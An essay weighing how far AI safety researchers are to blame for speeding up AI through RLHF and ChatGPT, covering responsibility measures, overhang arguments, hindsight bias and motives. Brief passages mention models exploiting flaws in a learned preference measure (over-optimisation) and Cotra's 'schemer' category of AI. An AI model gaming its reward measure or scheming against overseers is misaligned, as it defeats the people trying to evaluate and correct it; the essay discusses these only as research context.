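The responsibility of 1/3 in the last row is for the full 24 months, which the slower lab could not have caused. Responsibility for just the first 15 months would be 1/4, since the slower lab could have caused those too. So a critic using this measure has to describe the outcome precisely.

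The case of the slower outside lab is probably closest to what happened. By early 2022 Google had built LaMDA, a conversational model, without RLHF, and Google researchers with no connection to alignment had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that all these systems use. Somebody outside the community would have released a good chatbot eventually. But Google had not done so by November 2022, and only ChatGPT's success made it hurry.

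The measures can differ on who matters most. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest responsible group that a person belongs to, not on how many such groups there are. Suppose one large lab could have built the chatbot alone, while two small labs could have done it only by pooling their work, and all three went ahead. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the Shapley value assigns 16 of the 24 months to the large lab and 4 to each small one, which seems much fairer.

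The Shapley value has its own difficulty because somebody has to decide whom to include. If we add a chip-maker that all three equal labs in the earlier example needed, it gets 18 months and each lab's share drops from 8 to 2, though the labs have done exactly what they did before. One could go on adding investors, universities and electricity companies until everyone's share was tiny. The labs' defenders will therefore want to include more participants than their critics will.

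Ngo's advice amounts to replacing the individual's counterfactual impact with the group's, though he doesn't use any of this arithmetic. He recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for many others too, partly because others will copy them and partly because people who reason similarly will tend to make the same decision. By this rule, someone at one of the three labs should consider the 24 months in the table's last column rather than the 0 in its first. But the rule doesn't settle what the group should do. A commenter who wants safety-minded people to stay in the labs imagined all of them leaving at once, and concluded that AI would then be built by people who don't worry about it. Another commenter noticed that this argument used Ngo's own rule to reach the opposite conclusion.

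The difference between one person's effect and the group's is also large in real estimates. A third commenter, who thinks the community's influence on the pace of AI matters less than Ngo thinks it does, estimated that influence at two to four years at the very most. Christiano's guess for his own effect, described below, is a few days.

### Blame and what the agent believed

Someone can be responsible for an outcome that they had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is roughly the responsibility the agent should have expected to bear, given what they believed. It is the average of the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each situation was.

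*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a firing squad in which only one marksman has a live bullet and nobody knows who. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each marksman's degree of blame is the probability he assigned to having the live bullet. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has it gets a blame of 1 for a death he didn't cause.

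This matters for the excuse "someone else would have done it", because people who say it usually aren't certain. Suppose the head of one of the three labs is 80% sure that both of the others are about to build the chatbot, and thinks there is a 20% chance that neither is. Her responsibility is 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.47. She should also expect to bring dangerous AI 4.8 months closer (20% of 24), even if it later turns out that the other labs were building the chatbot all along. The excuse is therefore complete only for someone who was sure that others would have done it.

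"Blame" here is a technical term, and a high degree of it need not mean that anyone did wrong. The marksmen, for example, may have been carrying out a lawful order. The measure also leaves out any good the act did. It assigns too little blame to careless people, since someone who never considers that a chatbot might start a race gets no blame for starting one. A critic could replace the agent's actual beliefs with those of a careful person in the same position, but would then have to show what those beliefs would have been at the time.

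### What RLHF did

Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, and still thought that working on RLHF had been right. The more ambitious methods he hoped for, such as debate (in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers), also depend on training models with scarce and expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical. He argued that building the simple version would show where it really failed, and that it would be hard to interest anyone in the deeper problems until then.

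He weighed this against a harm he considered small. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it became worthwhile. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

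Habryka was astonished that anyone could think RLHF unimportant so soon after ChatGPT's release, because he thought it was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to access, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

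They then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending, and that the race itself might make a large difference.

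Habryka's 16 weeks and Christiano's few days aren't comparable, because the 16 weeks are for the release of ChatGPT and the few days are for Christiano's own work. Christiano had no part in the release, having left OpenAI almost two years earlier. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's share of that would be smaller, because other people also developed RLHF, and smaller still if somebody else would soon have developed it anyway.

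Christiano believed that Schulman's team had developed ChatGPT and would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without him. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued that it would help to commercialise AI. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced, and the only other team he knew of was at Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Ngo made the same argument about the whole field three years later. I find the argument persuasive about timing, but it shows only that the known replacements came from the same circle. Commercial labs had less reason to look for a method that others were already developing and publishing.

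Christiano also objected to how Habryka was assigning causes. He argued that if one credits $10 billion to ChatGPT and similar sums to other causes, such as GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's money, the effects will add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment. A commenter answered with the case of the two founders, whose counterfactual impacts rightly add up to more than the company. Christiano later softened his objection. He pointed out that if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because the squares of the effects have to add up, rather than the effects themselves.

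The evidence about RLHF itself was thin. Habryka took Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in early 2023, to show what a company gets without RLHF. Sydney behaved so erratically that he called it "economically unviable". But he was relying on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Ngo also uses Sydney as evidence, and states as fact that it had no RLHF.

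Ngo's other evidence is the InstructGPT result, in which raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to the far larger GPT-3. He argues that if RLHF can make up for a hundredfold difference in size, Christiano can't plausibly claim that imitation would have done nearly as well. This argument works only if OpenAI had trained the larger model by imitation. Ngo says it had, but the OpenAI sentence he quotes mentions only GPT-3. A comparison with an untuned GPT-3 would show only that some tuning helps a great deal, which Christiano never denied.

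Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, thought the result was probably overfitted, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please such raters. In a footnote to *What just happened?*, Ngo called this plausible but said it didn't change his point much. When a reader asked why not, he explained that an advantage much smaller than a hundredfold would still show that RLHF mattered, then conceded that such overfitting could bring the number "a long way down".

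Ngo fell back on a different complaint, that Christiano had helped publish a result showing enormous effects from RLHF and then left it out of his retrospective. He says that if Christiano thought the result was misleading, he should have explained why. That is a fair criticism of the retrospective, but it is about Christiano's candour and doesn't help establish what RLHF did.

Christiano made two concessions that bear more directly on the balance of good and harm. First, most of the follow-up research that RLHF was supposed to make possible did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected methods like debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so developing RLHF early, rather than waiting for somebody else to do it, helped less than he had hoped. Second, he thought critics had a better argument against people like him for helping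 to train large language models at all than for working on RLHF.

### The overhang argument

So far the 24 months in the example have counted entirely as harm. Christiano and others disagree, because they think faster progress now means slower progress later. They argue, roughly, that most useful safety work will happen when AI is nearly dangerous, since researchers can then study real failures and governments have something to react to. They therefore think that the length of that stage matters most, and that companies that reach it late can rush through it with the chips and money that have built up in the meantime.

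Suppose that with an early start, AI reaches the nearly dangerous stage in 2030 and takes three years to get through it, while with a late start, it reaches that stage in 2032 but takes only one year. Dangerous AI arrives in 2033 either way, but the early start gives researchers two more years with the systems they most need to study. Christiano had something like this in mind when he wrote that he would much rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company spending $1 billion can increase its spending tenfold much more easily than one already spending $10 billion.

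People have used this reasoning to support very different conclusions. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post about proposals to pause AI, separates the claim that a pause would do net harm from the claim that it would help less than one might think. Christiano makes the weaker claim in his retrospective, writing that overhangs "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF. On that view, acceleration does less harm, but still some. If overhangs cancelled 18 of the 24 months in the first example, each lab's Shapley share of the harm would fall from 8 months to 2. Altman used the argument to support speeding up AI for its own sake, a conclusion that would need the stronger claim.

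Ngo's main objection is that the supposed limits on later progress keep failing to hold. Hardware was the last limit that defenders could rely on, and he thinks it looks doubtful because AI's success has drawn so much money into building more hardware. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many safety researchers, including Christiano, also now take seriously the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress no longer depends on new chips. If that happens, Ngo argues, work meant to use up spare hardware only brought the singularity closer.

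One commenter replied that Ngo had this last point backwards, because even AI that improves only its own software must run on existing chips, and will improve more slowly if there are fewer of them. This answers the logical objection, but another commenter argued that the timing had been about as bad as possible, because AI would probably start improving itself before anyone had used up the spare hardware, and just as spending on new hardware was growing fastest.

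Others in the thread disagreed about how hardware responds. One argued that chip factories were already working at capacity, so more money could not produce many more chips soon. Another thought the rush to build hardware would have come whenever the race started, and would have been steeper after a later start, but wanted someone to quantify this. A reader who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing now doubted that delaying language models and agents by four years would have made later progress much faster. Sam Marks, who defends much of Christiano's record, called the arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

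The commenter who defended the argument most carefully granted that it could fail if impressive AI led people to invest more in hardware. This concession weakens the argument in ChatGPT's case. Habryka complained that ChatGPT attracted investment, and Christiano himself attributed its success to showing the public how good language models had become. An early advance that nobody outside the field noticed might have used up some of the overhang. But ChatGPT also increased the overall supply of hardware, and the more hardware it led companies to build, the less it can have slowed later progress.

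## Judging past strategy by what was known at the time

The overhang argument looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2017, partly because of later hardware spending. Whether this counts against someone who believed it in 2017 depends on how we judge decisions. We can judge a decision ex ante, by what the person knew or could reasonably have found out when making it, or ex post, by how it turned out. Someone who drives home drunk without hurting anyone has made a decision that was bad ex ante but fine ex post.

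### Moral luck

Many people think blame should depend only on whether a decision was reasonable given what was known at the time, because nobody controls luck. Yet they blame a drunk driver who kills a child far more than an equally drunk one who found the road empty. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this problem "moral luck" in a pair of 1976 papers.

Nagel thought that luck affects which choices people face as well as how those choices turn out, and that if we ignored everything people don't control, we would have almost nothing left to judge them for. Most people in AI safety, for example, never had the chance to turn down a job at OpenAI. A commenter under *What just happened?* pointed out that outsiders usually can't tell who chose to stay away from the labs and who lacked the credentials to get in.

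Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. The painter will have some defence of his choice only if he becomes a great artist, and he can't know when he leaves whether he will. Williams thought that failure would show the choice to be wrong only if the man failed as a painter. If an injury on the voyage stopped him from painting, nobody would learn whether he had the talent.

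The same distinction applies to people who founded AI companies in the name of safety. If an earthquake destroyed a careful lab's data centres, the lab's plan would fail, but this would not show that the founders had reasoned badly. If the lab took the lead and still could not slow down, that would count against the plan, because the founders had expected a lead to give them room to be careful.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

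In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, on average. Those who had been told the British won gave it 57%. He told other groups that a different outcome had occurred, and they too tended to rate the outcome they had heard about as more likely. This effect, known as hindsight bias, persisted in a further experiment in which he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

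Outcome bias is a related error in judging how good a decision was, rather than how predictable its outcome was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking 20 students to rate decisions in 15 medical cases. The students rated the same decision more highly when it had succeeded, even though they believed the outcome should not affect their judgement. However, each student saw both the successful and unsuccessful versions of a case, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

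Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of a scenario. A 55-year-old man with heart pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The versions differed in whether he or his doctor decided to go ahead, and in whether the operation succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

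The outcome shifted the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among participants who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). Baron and Hershey had found effects of 0.21 to 0.53, but those came from repeated ratings by the same people, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication.

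In this experiment, whether the patient survived the operation was irrelevant to judging the choice, because everyone knew the odds. He could expect ten more years without the operation and nearly fourteen with it, counting the 8% chance of dying at once (92% of 15 years).

Because nobody knew the odds when OpenAI was founded, the outcome is more informative. Suppose that careful planners' projects go wrong 30% of the time and careless planners' projects 60% of the time, and that a planner is initially equally likely to be careful or careless. After a failure, the probability that the planner was careful falls from 50% to 33%. So a critic may reasonably think less of someone's judgement after a bad result, but a single bad result doesn't show that it was poor. Judging AI strategy by its results is harder still because, although ChatGPT did speed up investment, nobody yet knows whether the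 world will get through the arrival of much more powerful AI, which is the outcome that everyone in this dispute cares about most.

### Two corrections to Ngo's history

Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Ngo grants that this may have been good reasoning at the time, but thinks it much more likely that people were rationalising what they wanted to do. He argues that anyone scared of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), yet alignment researchers at all three companies built large language models and then added RLHF.

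This is the right sort of evidence for an ex ante criticism, because it compares what people did with what they said they believed at the time. It isn't conclusive, since someone could consistently think that a language model with a little reinforcement learning added is much safer than an agent trained only by reinforcement learning.

A reader then pointed out that Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, had "very much liked the RLHF paper". Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a bit away from thinking that the work had predictably gone badly and towards "it was a reasonable bet at the time". If even a severe critic had approved, it would be harder to argue that any honest person should have foreseen the harm.

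Another commenter later clarified that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper about training models to summarise text, and had particularly liked its treatment of over-optimisation. A model trained too hard to score well on a learned measure of human preference exploits the measure's flaws, so its answers get worse while its scores improve. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been happy to see researchers realise that the method "breaks down if you load it too much" and then measure how much. He called this unprecedented at the time. The first commenter thought that another of Yudkowsky's posts might show broader approval.

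With this correction, the evidence suggests only that the researchers were studying how their method failed, as one would hope alignment researchers would. It does little to show whether they should have expected RLHF to help turn language models into products, which is the harm Ngo complains of. Ngo also noted that his idea of good science differs significantly from Yudkowsky's, so Yudkowsky's approval could not settle the matter for him.

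Objections made at the time would be better evidence of what people could have foreseen. The former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team who disputed Ngo's account of people's reasoning remembers telling everyone involved with WebGPT that the honesty argument for it was obviously bad. That memory may well be accurate, but people who know how something turned out are poor judges of how foreseeable it was, and their memories of having foreseen it may be unreliable for the same reason. Alexander's and Hoffman's posts, from 2015 and 2017, don't rely on memory. But Alexander and Hoffman were objecting to OpenAI's openness and to a race between labs, so their posts don't show that anyone foresaw what RLHF would do.

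The other correction concerned Amodei. In 2020 his team at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Ngo credits the paper with doing a lot to make academic researchers take AGI seriously. Ngo's essay originally contrasted Amodei with people who had kept dangerous ideas to themselves, and said Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even this paper.

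One reader pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. A reader had also heard from a "well-placed source" some years earlier that Amodei had opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo had any evidence that Amodei had pushed for publication. Ngo had none, and had inferred it because Amodei led the work and was the paper's senior author. He still found it hard to see how a paper could come out against its team leader's wishes, and suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei, but he withdrew the claim with a note in the essay.

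Ngo had inferred the decision from its result, a published paper. The new evidence shows that the original claim had too little support. It doesn't establish that Amodei behaved well, since it consists of a second-hand report and a delay that could have had several causes. The correction was incomplete. In the section on OpenAI, Ngo still counts the paper's release as evidence that Amodei was not following "a coherent and sensible plan", although the delay and the reported opposition are relevant to that claim too.

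### Marks's argument about his own career

Marks had found that he would have made Christiano's choices himself, and he treated Ngo's history as a possible reason to change jobs. He accepts that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and argues that if their policy made things worse, he should change his own. He promises that in that case he won't argue that this time will be different. His decision therefore depends on whether prosaic alignment research (work on existing kinds of neural network) has made things worse.

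Marks agrees that alignment research made AI more valuable commercially, but thinks this was almost inevitable. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are failures of alignment, so work on even the deepest problems would probably make the products better too. If all good alignment work speeds up AI to some extent, the fact that a piece of work did so doesn't show it was a mistake.

Marks also thinks things could be much worse. Current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out something like their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also of some use on tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as investigating how another AI behaved, though they could have been good only at making money. Marks suspects much of this is because AI was built out of language models. He wants Ngo to weigh such benefits against the acceleration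 instead of assuming the benefits are close to zero.

Marks also thinks Christiano was right to start with RLHF before moving on to debate, because without a simple baseline nobody could tell whether debate's results came from the debating or just from the human labels it also used. That was a good reason given what was known at the time, and it would remain one even if debate never worked.

One commenter argued that the benefits are likely to be small because companies will sooner or later fix any problem that embarrasses them or costs them money. Safety researchers who fix such a problem early would therefore gain little, and they would leave less time for the obscure problems that no company has a motive to solve. Another commenter replied that early work may still matter, since a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough to make the world wait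 for a solution. This commenter did accept the weaker claim that work on obvious problems makes less difference than one would naively expect.

Ngo declined to give the counterfactual account Marks wanted because he distrusts all such accounts. He agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but he thought people had mostly been lucky and warned against inferring from good results that the strategy was good.

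The warning against crediting a strategy for unexpected good results is sensible, but it also applies to blaming a strategy for unexpected bad ones. ChatGPT's success surprised almost everyone, so Ngo would have to show that the acceleration was foreseeable and the benefits were not. He may be right that no one can fully account for the effects, but then Marks's second premise remains unproven, and Marks's argument gives him no reason to leave.

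Ngo instead asked him to consider the years before the First World War. Ngo wrote that each country's leaders could give fairly reasonable arguments for arming, yet in hindsight they were all "obviously getting swept away" by paranoia and rationalisation. Historians still argue about how avoidable that war was, and Fischhoff's results should make us distrust appeals to what is obvious in hindsight. Still, the analogy illustrates how a series of defensible steps can lead somewhere terrible. Marks thought it applied mainly to people trying to help their preferred company win, and less to those who resembled wartime medics or, more contentiously, engineers who make weapons more precise to spare civilians. Ngo liked the comparison with the engineers, and imagined peace campaigners joining weapons laboratories and making targeting so accurate that it set off a huge wave of investment in arms.

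### Failing by one's own aim

A critic can avoid some of these difficulties by holding people to their own stated aims. If a charity promises to reduce homelessness and increases it, we can call that a failure without deciding how much homelessness matters. Ngo's term "pessimization", which means producing the opposite of one's stated goal, appears to offer this kind of criticism. But a critic who says alignment researchers failed because they sped up AI is judging them by the critic's own aim, which puts slowing AI above everything else.

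The judgment then depends on which aim people stated. A commenter called Tom distinguished two charges Ngo might be making. If the aim was to make the arrival of AGI go well overall, Tom thought it very unclear whether the community had achieved the opposite. But if the aim was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, he found the charge plausible. He argued that if safety-minded people had all refused to do capabilities research, they would have done far more alignment work by the time AI reached its present level. He estimated that 90% of the safety-minded people at Anthropic were working on capabilities.

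Another commenter objected that Tom was using the wrong comparison. To pessimise something ordinarily means to leave it worse than if one had done nothing. Effective altruists would have done more for animals if none of them had worked on the long-term future, but nobody would say they had made things worse for animals. The commenter thought the safety community had succeeded by that standard, since without it there would be less alignment work at any given level of AI capability.

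Some invented figures show how both could be right. Suppose that when AI reaches a certain level, the world has 25 units of useful alignment work. Without the community it would have had 10, and if all the community's members had done only alignment research, it would have had 40. The community then added 15 units but fell 15 short of what it could have added. That is disappointing, but it is not the opposite of what the community aimed for. Tom agreed it was implausible that the community as a whole had made alignment worse in this sense.

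The charge is more plausible against particular people. The commenter who disputed Tom's comparison thought Anthropic's founders might have done more for capabilities than for alignment, especially if they drew people away from safety work. Tom suggested extending the charge to the founding of OpenAI, Amodei's work on scaling, Christiano's on RLHF and some of Irving's at DeepMind, though he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

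People may also have changed their aim. Tom thought that the community had moved from advancing alignment towards putting careful people in powerful positions, and called this an "amber flag". Changing aims can be reasonable when circumstances change, but he found a move from a cause to "empowering the good guys, aka ourselves" more suspicious than one from farm animals to preventing pandemics. The other commenter replied that this aim was not entirely new. MIRI had long talked about "pivotal acts", in which a responsible group uses powerful AI to make the world safe, and Anthropic's founders had probably always wanted safety-minded people in the room. But he agreed that Anthropic had probably gone further, from wanting to be in the room to wanting to win the race.

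Statements from the time would settle much of the disagreement about past strategy, but people often said too little. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, its employees and the wider community could have responded when it began to do so. He therefore wants people to state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their decisions if proved false, and to say publicly when those beliefs fail or their cruxes change. Without such a record, a critic who says someone failed at their own aim has to reconstruct that aim, and can easily choose one that makes the failure look worse.

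### Yudkowsky's forecasts as a track record

A person's record over many years is evidence about their judgement even if nobody can settle whether a particular choice was reasonable. Ben Garfinkel (2022), an AI governance researcher, used such a record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to argue against relying heavily on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were believing this because of who had said it. He thought they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time thinking about the subject.

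Garfinkel's clearest examples were old. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that improved itself and transformed the world. AI has since depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's side better. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, an unsuccessful project to build AI out of hand-written facts.

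One reader compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast, made when he was only about 20, to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel thought it was very different, because few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and work for years to prevent it. The forecast also closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, this was because he had underestimated the difficulty of alignment, not because he had been overconfident about technology.

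An early mistake is fair evidence if the person seems to have kept making it, but older mistakes should count for less. The 2008 debate is therefore a better example than the 1999 forecast, since Yudkowsky was by then in his late twenties and had worked on AI for years. Another commenter worried that people who fear one confident mistake will follow them for life may never try anything speculative, and thought effective altruism already had too few people who did.

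The selection of examples is a bigger problem. Garfinkel described them as cherry-picked and said that a complete survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident prediction had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He dropped this claim when he realised he couldn't show these were the main predictions, but kept the examples, which were the first that had come to mind. He also admitted to not having properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views. A list of failures can show that someone is fallible, but not how often they are wrong or whether other people do better.

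Ngo was among the post's strongest critics. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, since people who avoid bold claims have no bold mistakes to find. He also pointed to hindsight bias, because once everybody knows the arguments for AI risk, it is hard to appreciate how much worse most people would have been at coming up with them. Ngo therefore recommended taking Yudkowsky's ideas very seriously while discounting his probabilities.

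Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that the probabilities matter to anyone deciding how to spend money. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, as Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky believed, then preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, pandemic work loses less than half its value. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still cut the value of pandemic work by a factor of 20.

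In the same discussion, Ngo proposed asking how well a person's past recommendations would have worked out, as a better test than their predictions. He warned that the results are very noisy because history runs only once, and that one has to look at people's reasoning to tell who was good from who was lucky. Christiano's defenders could have quoted this warning in 2026, and Marks could have used it to question his own promise to abandon a policy because of how it turned out. In 2022 Ngo thought the test was easy to apply to Yudkowsky, whose main effect had been to get people working on alignment much earlier, which Ngo called "robustly good". Four years later, Ngo wrote in his essay that alignment research was not robustly good for the world under any widely used definition of it.

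## Claims about motives

A poor track record suggests that somebody's judgement is unreliable, but it doesn't show why. The person may have made a mistake, reasoned with a bias, avoided seeing something they half knew, or said what they believed to be false. Critics often conflate these explanations, though accusing someone of motivated reasoning is very different from accusing them of lying. Ngo says in *What just happened?* that the community failed to tell those two apart.

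### Error, bias, self-deception and lying

A critic can show that someone erred by pointing to a false conclusion or a weak argument, without explaining what caused it. Wei Dai, a long-time LessWrong writer, thinks that error explains more than Ngo allows. Commenting on Ngo's previous post in the series, also called *What just happened?*, Dai argued that people are very bad at strategy and philosophy in general. He gave the example of MIRI, which he said had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating this, and readers' votes suggested that some agreed with Ngo. If Dai is even partly right, people at an organisation with far less money than the labs made serious strategic mistakes that weren't caused by large salaries, though the wish to save the world might still have distorted their thinking.

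Another commenter on that post had an even simpler explanation. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak, and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. In that case the community could have got a bad result without anyone reasoning badly. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* similarly criticises Ngo's account of activist movements and recommends looking at ordinary causes of failure instead.

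Biased mistakes tend to fall in one direction. If honest mistakes fall equally often on either side, ten independent mistakes will all favour a person's employer only about once in 1,000 cases. But a person's judgements are seldom independent, and one wrong assumption about how fast AI will improve could push all ten the same way. Bias also doesn't always come from wanting something. Sam Marks of Anthropic pointed out that people can see the effects of acting more easily than the effects of holding back, so they tend to overrate action in hindsight. Motivated reasoning is bias that comes from a person's wishes. To show it, a critic should compare how the person treats welcome and unwelcome arguments of similar quality.

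A self-deceived person has some access to the truth and avoids it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra divided possible AI systems into saints, sycophants and schemers. Ngo treats these as a spectrum and applies it to people too. He thinks human sycophants flinch away from criticising powerful people, or even from feeling cynical about them. He remembers doing this with Altman's overhang argument. The later chip plans contradicted that argument more than Ngo had been able to consider possible. Nobody else could have observed his flinch, so unless the person confesses, a critic has to rely on indirect signs, such as an obvious question the person never asked, or a justification that keeps changing while the conduct stays the same.

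Jan Kulveit, of the Prague alignment group, thinks people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful. He doubts that many people decide to help kill everyone for a lot of money. He doesn't think intelligence protects people from this self-deception, because smarter people produce cleverer justifications. If he is right, most people who have deceived themselves will sincerely deny it.

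To prove that someone lied, a critic needs evidence of what that person believed at the time, such as a private message or a different story told to somebody else. Ngo writes that Altman "had been lying about his motivations". Altman's chip plans would show this if he already had them when he made the argument about overhangs, but Ngo doesn't establish when the plans began.

Critics disagreed about whether Leopold Aschenbrenner was deceiving himself or just reasoning badly. He worked on safety at OpenAI, then wrote *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the race to superintelligence, and started an investment fund of the same name. Ngo, who knows him, thinks he deceived himself by reasoning that a race would happen anyway and that calling for one would at least get safety ideas to important people. A reader replied with passages in which Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should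 race and will be safer if it does. The reader thought this was bad reasoning, but saw no self-deception in someone whose actions matched his stated views. The reader's evidence is better because anyone can check it, although no one can tell from an essay what its writer avoided thinking about.

### The case for assuming good faith

The charity norm is the expectation that critics assume good faith and address the best version of an argument. Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *Conflict vs. Mistake* gave the community a vocabulary for it. Mistake theorists see people in politics as doctors who all want the patient to recover but disagree about the diagnosis, so they need evidence and debate. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between groups that want different things, so debate matters much less than which side wins. Alexander thought mistake theory was generally more useful, but allowed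 that both could be partly true.

This distinction is about whether people share goals, which doesn't settle whether they are honest. An ally, for example, may lie for the common cause. Ngo blames the community's "mistake theory norms" for protecting people at the AI companies, but many of those people shared the community's goals, at least at first.

Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a set of guidelines written for LessWrong, asks people to behave as if the other person is also trying to reach the truth, and to keep at least two explanations in mind. It doesn't forbid claims about motives, but it asks people to be most careful when they describe what is going on in someone else's head. Similarly, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, another set of guidelines, says that someone who believes one explanation should ask what evidence they have that a different one isn't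 true.

One reason for such rules is that honest people can start from assumptions so different that they look dishonest to each other. In an older LessWrong argument about how to criticise organisations that control a lot of money, one participant thought critics badly underestimated this. The participant argued that Yudkowsky had needed about two years of daily blogging to teach readers to think in his terms, so a stranger's reasoning might easily look dishonest to someone who had heard only ten minutes of it.

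Another reason is that debate can work even when the debaters are biased. *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* describes rationalising as a preference for looking for new arguments for a conclusion one has already reached. In a debate, someone else looks for arguments on the other side, so an audience can compare the arguments without deciding who is sincere. But this requires an opponent who is willing to speak, and Ngo complains that hardly anyone was.

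Marks interpreted Ngo charitably in their exchange, and it worked well. He wrote out what he took to be Ngo's view, in terms that made sense to him. In this version, even good safety research does harm by lending respectability to "AI safety", a label companies use to recruit people for capabilities work. Ngo replied that this was part of his view but not the main part. He was more interested in whether people who conclude that their work is good for the world are using a kind of reasoning that is easily corrupted. That is a much better question than whether Marks is sincere, because Marks can answer it by showing how he reasons.

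### What good faith can hide

A norm of assuming good faith benefits liars most, because it gives them the same hearing as everyone else. In *What just happened?*, Ngo partly sets the norm aside because he thinks strict adherence to it has worked out very badly. He still tries to be fair, but he now treats people's accounts of their own motives as less authoritative than rationalists usually do.

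Ngo thinks Altman benefited particularly from the charity norm because he seems so earnest. Altman's voice and body language suggest sincerity, and he does enough out of real enthusiasm that people can explain away the rest. By Ngo's account, people who catch him in even a minor lie abruptly stop trusting him, then struggle to explain why. As a result, far more people have turned against Altman than one would expect from the concrete evidence. Under a strict charity norm, their testimony counts for little. But former colleagues with an unfair grudge might look much the same from outside, so others need to hear about at least some of the incidents to tell the difference.

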